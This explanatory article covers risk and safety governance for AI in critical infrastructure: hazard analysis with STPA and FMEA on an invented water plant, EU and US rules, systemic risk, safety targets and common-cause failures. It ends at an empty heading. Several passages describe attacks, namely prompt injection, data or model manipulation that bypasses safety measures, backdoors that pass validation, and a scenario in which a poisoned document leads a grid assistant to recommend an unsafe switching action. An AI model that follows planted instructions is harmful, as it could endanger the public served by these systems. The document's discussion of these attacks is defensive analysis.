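# Risk and safety governance for AI in critical sectors: risk assessment, red-teaming, fail-safes, certification and monitoring

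## What AI does in critical sectors and who answers for its safety

A critical sector is one whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or essential services. The usual examples are energy, water, transport, health care, finance, aviation and nuclear power. Organisations in these sectors use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly to advise their staff and sometimes to run equipment. Safety governance covers the methods and rules that these organisations, their suppliers and their regulators use to try to keep that AI from causing serious harm, and to check whether they have succeeded. Checking is harder because the worst failures, such as poisoned water supplies or regional blackouts, are rare, and nobody can wait for enough of them to estimate how often an AI system causes one.

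### From advice to control

Much of this AI only gives advice. A maintenance system monitors a generator's vibration and temperature and forecasts a breakdown, and an engineer decides whether to open the machine. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, describes a fictional case of this kind. The operator wants 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The risk recorded in the case is that a wrong forecast leads staff to replace equipment too early. A missed breakdown would be worse than an early replacement, but it would leave the plant no worse off than it was without the system, unless staff had stopped making their own inspections.

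Since 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed hospitals to use triage software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist early. If the software misses a stroke, the scan still reaches a radiologist in the ordinary queue.

Banks use AI closer to the decision. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) lists credit decisions, payments and fraud detection among the uses its examiners evaluate. Its framework uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where older documents use "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* traces the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed US agencies to swap the terms but left the legal definitions unchanged for now.

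In other cases the AI acts on equipment directly. Google and DeepMind reported in 2018 that an AI system was running the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which a conventional local control system verified before applying. It is undecided how far power companies will let AI control equipment directly. The National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), an October workshop, described AI tools as spreading quickly through the electricity system, but also asked participants to discuss whether autonomous grid operation is realistic.

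An error generally does more harm the closer the AI is to physical equipment. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) contrast a bank, where a failed model may send someone a needless fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failed control system may cut off power or water. Their bank example is mild, though, and a fault that stopped payments across a country would be as serious as a blackout.

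Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and signals. Engineers often sort it by the Purdue Model, which runs from sensors and pumps at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. The table gives the AI uses that CISA and its partners place at each level. The water-plant equipment in the last column is an illustration.

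| Level | AI uses in the guide by CISA | Equipment at a water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump |
| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state | Programmable controller that sets the pump's speed |
| 2: local supervision | Early detection of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators | Control-room screens |
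| 3: site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators | Database of past readings |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Workflow improvement, including with language models and AI agents; threat detection across plant and office data | Planning and billing systems |

Predictive models are the main type of AI at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, typically sit at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners hold that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, and they advise keeping a person in the loop where AI actively controls equipment. Their table includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how common any of them is. They also note that suppliers have begun to build AI into their devices, some of which may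 need an internet connection to function. Operators can therefore acquire AI when they order replacement parts.

### Why learned behaviour is harder to assure

These sectors have used automation for decades, and most of the older systems follow rules that an engineer wrote. For example, a rule might raise a pump's speed by a set amount when the chlorine reading falls below a set value. Another engineer can read that rule, see the threshold and test the system on either side of it. A machine-learning model has no such written rules. A training program adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the model's outputs fit past data, and the model's behaviour depends on all those numbers together.

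A controller that reads ten sensors, each with ten possible levels, can receive ten billion combinations of readings. If it applies a rule with one threshold, an engineer can divide these combinations into two groups and argue that the rule treats every member of a group the same way, so a few tests cover billions of cases. A learned model usually has no such grouping, so a good result on one input is weaker evidence about similar inputs. The difference is one of degree, because a conventional program with a million lines of code can also be too complex for reviewers to check fully.

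CISA and its partners also list drift and data collection among the difficulties. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in what they imply, that makes its outputs less reliable. A plant can cause drift by altering its production process, even if the model stays the same. Good sensor readings are hard to collect across scattered sites, and safety-related edge cases are hard to capture at all. The model may therefore have learned least about the conditions in which an error would do the most harm.

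After a fault, staff who cannot tell why a model produced an output will struggle to correct it or to satisfy an auditor. Researchers are developing tools that explain individual outputs, but the agencies regard it as an open question whether such tools are good enough for operational technology. Language models also sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, and they can answer the same question differently because their developers usually build in some randomness. Operators still have reason to use learned models, which can capture relationships among many variables that are too complex for hand-written rules.

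### Who answers for what

An AI system may pass through several organisations before it goes into service. The model developer trains the model and knows its training data best. An equipment supplier builds the model into a product, such as a pump controller, and may have bought the model from someone else. The operator, such as a water company, decides where to use the product, connects it to the plant, trains the staff and runs it day to day. A sector regulator, such as an aviation authority or a bank supervisor, sets and enforces the rules for the operator's service. A certifier checks a product or an organisation against a standard or a law. This check can be part of a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements.

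The operator answers to the public for the service and often knows least about the model. CISA and its partners try to close that gap through contracts. They urge operators to demand:

- details of every AI feature in a product, and of where the supplier hosts the model;
- notice when the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- limits on the supplier's use of plant data for training;
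- the power to switch AI features off.

These are sensible demands, but a small water company may lack the bargaining power to get them from a large supplier.

The same agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, their term for physical safety. The statement does not specify which humans, or in which of four or five companies. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's November bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as a matter for future work.

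### Binding law: the EU AI Act

Ordinary sector law already binds operators, whatever technology they use. A water company that supplies harmful water is answerable for it whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned model chose the dose of treatment chemicals. Laws written specifically for AI are newer, and the most prominent is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act classifies risk as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. As adopted, it treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act imposes extensive documentation, risk management and control duties for high-risk systems.

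Those duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and the Council approved a postponement in mid-2026 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and high-risk AI embedded in products must comply from 2 August 2028.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, AI that only assists users or optimises performance no longer counts as high-risk automatically, provided that its failure poses no risk to health or safety. A maintenance forecaster might well avoid automatic high-risk status under this test. A chlorine controller is a harder case, because its supplier could market it as a way to save chemicals, yet a wrong dose can make people ill. The supplier might reply that other safeguards would catch the wrong dose.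 The controller's classification would then depend largely on whether the regulator takes those safeguards into account when judging the risk of failure.

The official reason for the delay is that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin. The standards were still unfinished in July 2026. According to Danish Standards, member states had approved the one on quality management, but drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public comment. Even after a standard is published, the European Commission must harmonise it before companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. Without harmonised standards, each supplier would have to guess what the law's general wording requires of a pump controller, and each inspector might guess differently.

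Digital-rights groups such as EDRi attacked the wider package of amendments as a rollback of protections. A more specific objection concerns critical infrastructure. The Act as adopted exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If that exemption moves with the new dates, systems installed during the extra sixteen months will also be exempt, and industrial equipment stays in place for a long time. Pendleton and colleagues, writing mainly about the United States, similarly argue that safeguards are cheaper to add now than after AI has become part of how infrastructure runs. The objection is strong for long-lived equipment, though it would be stronger if the standards had been ready.

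### Voluntary guidance: NIST and the joint guide

American guidance for operators is largely voluntary. NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework is a general method for managing AI risks across a system's life and was not written for equipment such as pumps and breakers, so in April 2026 NIST announced a profile, an adaptation of the framework for critical infrastructure.

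Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in a short concept note, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices and state their requirements in terms developers and suppliers can act on. It is also meant to settle shared definitions and deal with old equipment, scattered sites and rigorous testing. The systems they envisage include plant monitors that detect when conditions leave the range engineers have verified, and optimisers that degrade gracefully and alert a supervisor. They also list deterministic behaviour and explainability as needs of the sector, the properties learned models have most trouble providing. The note gives aims but no test methods or acceptable failure rates.

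On the accompanying web page, *Concept Note*, NIST invites operators and suppliers from every sector to join a community of interest and comment. NIST appears not to have released a public draft of the profile by early December 2026. Its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still linked to the concept note when NIST last changed the page on 30 September.

The joint guide by CISA and its partners is also voluntary, but it deals more directly with industrial operations. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether operational technology needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. Under the second principle, operators should check whether an established technology would do the job before turning to AI. The agencies also concede that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so operators have few recognised standards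 to follow for AI in control systems.

### An invented water plant

In a hypothetical water-treatment plant, a learned controller reads the sensors and sets the chlorine dose every five minutes, making 288 decisions a day, or about 105,000 a year. Too little chlorine lets bacteria survive, and too much can harm the people who drink the water. A separate limiter, a small program with fixed rules, blocks dangerous settings before they reach the pump. An independent analyser at the outlet measures the chlorine in the treated water and can shut off the supply. If one in ten million of the controller's decisions were dangerous, it would make a dangerous decision about once every 95 years.

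In safety engineering, a hazard is a system state that can lead to harm if conditions turn unfavourable, such as wrongly dosed water on its way to the outlet. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The safety target is the highest rate allowed for a given harm, such as how often harmful water may reach homes. The operating domain is the range of conditions for which engineers designed the system and showed that it works, including how warm and muddy the river can be.

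The limiter is a runtime monitor, which checks an AI system's inputs or outputs during operation and can intervene. The analyser and its shut-off valve form a fail-safe, which brings the system to a safe state when something goes wrong. In a safe state, the hazard is under control. Here that means closing the outlet, but the plant cannot keep it closed for long because the town needs water.

The limiter and the analyser catch different errors. A low dose that is safe on a clear day may be dangerous after a storm has washed mud and bacteria into the river. A limiter with fixed bounds would let that dose through, leaving only the analyser to protect the town. Each safeguard has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. If both guard against the same error and fail independently, the operator can multiply the two probabilities to get the chance that both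 fail. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once, makes that calculation invalid, and a single power fault might be enough to cause one. If the supplier sent the same faulty update to two hundred plants, this would be a case of systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads across organisations or sectors or strikes many of them at once. A dangerous dose that the limiter blocked would be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

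The operator's tasks follow a rough order, starting with finding the hazards, setting a safety target and testing the controller against it. The next task is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. The operator then sets up fail-safes and human oversight, and prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator or supplier uses the safety case to seek whatever certification the sector requires. Once the controller is running, the operator monitors it, controls updates, reports incidents and, if necessary, takes it out of service.

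## Finding the hazards, including those that spread between organisations

Before an operator can set a safety target or design a test, its engineers need to know what could go wrong. One method for finding out is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed and describes with John Thomas in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). It suits AI controllers well because it treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part of a plant works as its designer intended.

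### Analysing the water plant

The analysts start with losses, the outcomes that the company and the public will not accept. For the invented water plant two will do: people fall ill from the water, or the town runs out of it. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- H1: water with too little chlorine is on its way to the outlet.
- H2: water with too much chlorine is on its way to the outlet.
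- H3: the outlet stays closed while the town's storage tank runs low.

H3 belongs on the list because closing the outlet is the remedy for H1 and H2.

The next step is to draw a control diagram, in which each box represents something that gives commands and each arrow represents a command or information. The human operator can change the chlorine target or switch to manual dosing. The learned controller proposes a dose every five minutes, and the limiter passes it to the pump or blocks it. Sensors report the river's muddiness, temperature and flow to the controller. The outlet analyser can close the valve and alert the operator. The supplier also has a box because it can send updates to the controller.

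Drawing the diagram can expose a problem before anyone looks for one. If water takes 40 minutes to travel from the pump to the outlet, the controller will make eight decisions before the analyser measures the effect of the first. At a flow of 600 cubic metres an hour, the plant could contain 400 cubic metres of wrongly dosed water when the valve closes, and someone would have to flush it out before the town's tank runs low.

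The analysts then take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA recognises four ways.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the water plant | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | No increase in dose when a storm muddies the river | H1 |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | An increase in dose when the water is already well chlorinated | H2 |
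| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An increase an hour after the mud arrives | H1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The storm dose continues after the river clears | H2 |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because "raise the dose" is safe in some and unsafe in others. The analysts write entries for the other boxes' commands in the same way. If the analyser keeps the valve shut for too long, for example, the result is H3.

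Finally, they look for causes. The controller might fail to raise the dose after a storm because mud has clogged a sensor, or because its training data included few storms. It might also send the correct command without the pump delivering that dose. If engineers set the limiter's upper bound from readings in ordinary weather, the limiter will block the high dose needed after a storm, and the pump will stay at its old setting. Water with too little chlorine will then flow towards the outlet, even though every component has done what its designer specified.

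Each cause leads to a safety requirement that somebody can meet:

- The controller must raise the dose within ten minutes of a stated rise in muddiness.
- The limiter must adjust its upper bound to the river's condition and alert the operator whenever it blocks a dose.
- The controller must treat a muddiness reading that has not changed for 30 minutes as a sensor fault.
- The supplier must not change the controller without the company's written consent.

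Testers can check the first three, but the last one belongs in a contract.

### Starting from the parts instead

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older, and the US military issued a procedure for it in 1949. Analysts list every component, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the plant. Many teams also score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. A stopped dosing pump might score 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and only 2 for detection because an alarm sounds at once, for a product of 54. An outlet analyser that freezes on a normal reading might score 9, 2 and 8, for a product of 144, so the team deals with the analyser first. The arithmetic is crude, because a small leak that could not poison anyone might score 4, 6 and 6, which also gives 144. In 2019 a joint handbook of the American and German car industries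 replaced the product with a table that gives severity the most weight.

An FMEA team would probably miss the limiter that blocks a correct dose, because nothing has failed. The team usually considers failures one at a time, so it can also overlook two minor faults that are dangerous together. Learned models are hard to list, because the entry "gives a wrong output" does not specify when the model will fail. STPA produces no likelihoods, so it cannot rank the hazards it finds, and analysts who leave part of the system out of the diagram miss every hazard that involves it.

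Comparative studies favour STPA for software, though not by much. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students analyse a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Those using STPA identified a wider range of software safety requirements than those using FMEA, but beginners needed more time. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019), Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to one car's collision-avoidance system, and the two produced similar results. The systems the students analysed were all conventional, so the 2015 result may not carry over to learned controllers, and no such comparison can count the hazards that every method missed. An operator with enough staff has good reason to use both methods, with FMEA for pumps and sensors and STPA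 for whatever controls them.

### Failure sources that AI brings

Analysts examine a conventional controller's rules and sensors to work out why it might give a dangerous command. A learned controller could also do so for other reasons, most of which don't involve a broken part.

One hazard is training data that does not represent the conditions the controller will meet. Three years of readings at the plant give about 315,000 examples. If those years included five severe storms of six hours each, only 360 examples, or about 0.1%, would come from storms. A model that was wrong on all 360 could still be right 99.9% of the time. Drift can cause similar errors later, for instance when builders replace an upstream farm with housing and the river no longer behaves as it did in the training data.

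Developers may also train a model to optimise something that is easy to measure instead of what the operator needs. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a serious case in American health care. A widely used program predicted patients' future costs to estimate their medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those flagged for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. At the water plant, a controller trained to keep the daily average of chlorine on target could meet that target while overdosing at night and underdosing during the day.

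Attackers can deliberately cause a model to make errors. CISA and its partners warn that someone who manipulates an AI system's data, model or software can get it to bypass safety measures. They also list prompt injection, in which text that a language model reads contains hidden instructions. Testing may not expose such tampering. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, points out that a model with a planted backdoor may pass validation if the test data never includes the backdoor's trigger.

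Two further sources of hazard are hard to find because they are undocumented. The first is shadow AI, which is Thapa and colleagues' term for staff use of AI that the organisation has not approved or recorded. For example, an engineer might paste the limiter's code into a public chatbot, ask for a fix and install the answer. The plant's control diagram would not show the chatbot. The second is a supplier silently replacing a model it hosts in the cloud, so that the hazard analysis covers a controller that is no longer in use.

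### How failures spread

All of these can happen at a single plant. To find systemic risks, the analysts have to identify what connects one plant to others, most obviously a common supplier.

The best-known example is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. The security company sent out an update for Falcon, its software for protecting Windows computers from attack. The update made Falcon look for a 21st input where the program supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch, and the company sent updates of this type to all its customers at once instead of in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Fewer than 1% of all Windows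 machines crashed, but many belonged to organisations that run essential services.

AI suppliers are also concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the three most common suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that British financial firms named, and 73% of the cloud providers. Buying from several suppliers helps less than it seems to, because their systems can still fail from a common cause. Research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, covered in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of deciding.

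Models can also do harm together even when none is faulty. If many banks train similar models on similar data, the models may all recommend selling the same assets on the same day. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of the major economies, listed such correlated behaviour among the main risks in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Bank of England raised the same concern in April 2025. In August 2007, before modern AI, several hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within days as they sold the same shares. A similar problem could arise in electricity if thousands of batteries used the same forecast and began charging in the same minute.

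A system's output can change the conditions it responds to. On 6 May 2010, a fund's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to recent trading volume. According to US market regulators, fast-trading firms passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Prosecutors later blamed a trader's deceptive orders as well. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar danger in power grids, where automatic protection systems could react to one another and worsen the disturbance they were meant to contain.

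Sectors also depend on each other. Pendleton and colleagues observe that infrastructure increasingly relies on AI, while AI relies on infrastructure because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. Failures can therefore spread in either direction. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup power almost simultaneously. The grid unexpectedly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to bring the voltage back down. These were data centres of all kinds, but AI is adding many more. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

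### The CSIRO framework and its grid assistant

Thapa and colleagues try to combine these mechanisms in one scheme of five "risk dynamics". They illustrate it with a hypothetical electricity company whose engineers use an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. An operator short of time accepts it. The change puts more stress on neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the false information and slow the recovery.

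| Dynamic | What it covers | In the grid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What AI newly lets attackers and defenders do | AI helps the attacker to craft a targeted deception |
| Infiltration pathways | How a compromise enters through data, models or suppliers | The attacker alters a document the assistant relies on |
| Cross-system propagation | How a failure travels | Other tools reuse the false information |
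| Control authority | Who or what really decides | A hurried operator approves a recommendation that is hard to check |
| Response capacity | Whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover | Supplier and operator are unsure who should act |

Thapa and colleagues rightly argue that classifying this event by attack type, as prompt injection, data poisoning or a supply-chain attack, does not explain how one altered document came to strain a grid. An STPA team could find most of the same chain, but only if its diagram included the suppliers and neighbouring grids as well as the company. The five dynamics are useful mainly as a reminder to include them. They provide a much less detailed procedure than STPA does.

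The evidence behind these dynamics is uneven. The reviewers kept 226 sources and could assign each to more than one dynamic. They assigned 157 to capability emergence and 23 to cross-system propagation. They call the evidence on propagation sparse, and consider AI-driven cascades between sectors plausible but not yet well documented.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in the United States soon raised the question of whether such a cascade had begun. Microsoft's email and messaging services failed worldwide on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide from about 3.30 p.m. until 8.15 p.m. Edwards reports in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* that about 12,000 flights were cancelled. On 16 November JPMorgan Chase's systems were disrupted for hours, and customers of other large banks also reported problems.

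That evening the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on Fox News that he believed AI was responsible. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Mullin was relying on an industry contact, whom he would not name, and that he called the incidents "all individually unrelated" in the same interview. The FAA, Microsoft and Chase each gave a different explanation, and none blamed AI.

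Later evidence suggests that the FAA's network failure had an ordinary cause. Its network contractor, L3Harris (2026), stated on 30 November that two types of router had proved incompatible despite years of testing. A recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit made the conflict worse, and a flood of messages overwhelmed the network. The instability reached 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The head of the FAA gave Congress a slightly different account, blaming a new router installed on a flawed fibre line (Scripps News, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). If the contractor is right, this was the kind of hazard that a component-by-component analysis tends to miss, because it lay in how two types of equipment worked together.

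AI does seem to have played an indirect part in the bank outages. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies have to install large numbers of fixes, and some of the fixes cause faults. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked badly installed fixes to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave a similar explanation for recent banking glitches, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). His bank had hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced its outage to a software release that morning, but neither identified the release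 as a security fix.

Officials and executives describe something closer to a common pressure, in which many organisations rush to change their software at the same time and for the same reason. No official has shown that an AI system running a bank or an airline failed. A hazard analysis limited to a company's own AI would miss this pressure, because the AI that finds flaws in the company's software may belong to someone else. Delay is also dangerous because attackers can use AI to exploit flaws that haven't been fixed.

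### Mapping dependencies

An operator can find some of these ties by mapping what each service needs. The water company would start with treated water at the outlet and work backwards through the pump, the controller, the model, the cloud that hosts it, the data feeds, the update channel, the power supply and the telephone network. It would ask each supplier to name its own suppliers, and would note how long the plant could run without each item. It would then look for any supplier that two safeguards both depend on.

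Suppose the controller runs in a commercial cloud, and the contractor who provides emergency crews schedules them through the same cloud. One outage would stop the automatic dosing and delay the crews who could dose by hand. If the storage tank lasts six hours and a crew takes eight to arrive, the town is without water for two hours. Neither the cloud nor the contractor looks alarming on its own. Staff also need to test the map by disconnecting a service on a quiet day and seeing what stops, since documents often leave something out.

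Thapa and colleagues recommend that AI products come with a list of their components, but they consider the tools for making such lists immature. They also caution that knowing where a model came from does not show that it behaves safely.

Even a careful map of dependencies can include only what suppliers will disclose. Each of two hundred water companies may know that it uses a certain model but not that the others do. The supplier knows its customers, but not what else they depend on. A large customer with a single contractor can struggle too. Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) reports that after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress that his department needed to watch its contractors more closely.

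Regulators are better placed to identify shared suppliers because they can combine partial records from many organisations. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and in November 2025 European supervisors used them to name 19 suppliers as critical to the whole sector. The method works, but it covers only finance, so a cloud company that also serves hospitals and water plants appears in the registers only as a supplier to financial firms. Even in finance, the Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked data.

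### Lists that are never complete

These methods identify only the hazards that people manage to imagine, so an accident could still come from something else. CISA and its partners call their own list of AI risks non-exhaustive, and STPA examines four ways a command can be unsafe, but only for commands that somebody included in the diagram.

Operators can still keep a hazard list up to date. A useful hazard log gives each entry an owner and records the assumptions behind it, such as "the river never gets muddier than this". Staff reopen the entry when an assumption fails, and return to the analysis after a supplier update, a change to the plant, a near miss, or an accident at another company with the same equipment. A small company may have only one engineer to do all this.

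A safeguard protects better if it does not depend on knowing the cause. The outlet analyser closes the valve when chlorine is too low, whether because of a storm, a hacker or an engineer's chatbot. But it measures only chlorine, so a spilled pesticide would pass through unless someone had put pesticides on the list of hazards.

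## Deciding how safe the system must be

No plant can remove every chance of harm, so once the operator has listed the hazards, someone has to decide how rare each harm must be. The invented water company sets its limit at one dangerous dose in 10,000 years, which amounts to a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. If 10,000 towns had such a plant, about one would receive dangerous water in a typical year, so the limit is less cautious than it sounds for a plant that may last 50 years.

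### Rates in aviation and industry

Aviation has the best-known target. A failure that would destroy an airliner may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours on average. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. The derivation assumes, as a round number, that 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, so each may contribute a hundredth of that rate. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the target allows each of these failures about once in 330 years.

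Regulators consider more than the rate. According to a summary of the European guidance by the training firm Sassofia (2024), designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure. The American circular on the subject, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, treats several failures as one if the maker cannot show that they are independent. A maker therefore cannot rely on a backup that the same fault might disable.

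Many industrial plants use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels. Each level limits the probability of failure on demand for a safeguard that acts only when needed, or the rate of dangerous failures per hour for a function that runs continuously.

| Integrity level | Chance of failure on demand | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
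|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

If the water plant's limiter fails once in 1,000 demands, it is at the best end of level 2. An outlet analyser that misses one dangerous dose in 10 falls just short of level 1.

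### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators combine numerical limits with a test of cost. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. It rules out risks in the top region, whatever their benefits, except for exceptional reasons. It regards those in the bottom region as broadly acceptable. People tolerate the risks in between in return for benefits such as electricity and water, provided that whoever creates a risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. A company must therefore add a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same scheme to nuclear sites.

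The upper limit is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The consultancy Risktec puts the top of the broadly acceptable region at one in a million for both. Actual risks are usually far below the upper limits. In the late 1990s, for example, the public's yearly risk of dying from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million.

Suppose a dangerous dose occurred once in 10,000 years and killed one in every hundred people who drank it. Each resident's yearly risk of death would be only one in a million, but in a town of 20,000 one such dose would kill 200 people. HSE separately limits the risk of such accidents, saying that one that kills 50 or more people should have a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 5,000. The plant's target of 1 in 10,000 is only a factor of two below that limit.

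Public feeling can also override risk calculations. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license adventure centres, even though the historic risk of death was low.

### Targets without a number

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is easy to explain, and it is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. It is also harder to measure. British roads have about five deaths per billion vehicle miles, but nobody keeps a separate count for careful drivers. Comparison with human performance suits water treatment less well, since few companies know how often their staff have chosen a dangerous dose by hand.

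The EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to reduce each risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit, and the maker is the first to judge what is acceptable. A single limit could hardly suit a law that covers both exam marking and gas supply, but sector regulators can set their own. Until they do, two suppliers of chlorine controllers could both claim to comply even if one accepted a risk a hundred times higher than the other.

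### Sharing a target among safeguards

A numerical target lets the water company decide how much to demand of each part. Suppose the learned controller proposes one dangerous setting a year. The limiter fails to block one in 1,000 of these, and the analyser misses one in 10 of those that get through:

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 a year

The plant just meets its target, although the controller alone is 10,000 times too dangerous.

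A common-cause failure would make this result much worse. Suppose the controller and the limiter share a muddiness sensor, and faults in that sensor cause 5% of the dangerous settings. During a storm, the sensor wrongly reports clear water. The controller sets a low dose, and the limiter allows it because it relies on the same false reading. Only the analyser is left to catch these settings, so they cause 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 dangerous doses a year. The other 95% add 0.000095. The total is about 0.0051 a year, or once in 200 years, some 50 times the target.

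The table shows what the company could do about it.

| Design | Dangerous doses a year | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail independently | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 5% of dangerous settings also blind the limiter | 0.0051 | 51 |
| The same, with a limiter ten times as reliable | 0.0050 | 50 |
| The same, with a second analyser of the same model | 0.0009 | 9 |
| Limiter has its own sensor, which cuts the shared 5% to 0.1% | 0.0002 | 2 |

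A better limiter would barely reduce the risk, because the limiter's own faults cause few of the failures. A second analyser would help more. If the two analysers failed independently, both would miss one dangerous dose in 100, but engineers usually assume that some share of failures, called the beta factor (β), affects both devices at once. If each device fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is about βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p at 0.1 and β at 10%, that is 0.018, or one in 55.

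The separate sensor prevents the most harm. If a dangerous dose would cause £50 million of harm, the sensor reduces expected harm by about £245,000 a year. A British company could not call a price of £20,000 grossly disproportionate to that benefit.

### Programs that fail together

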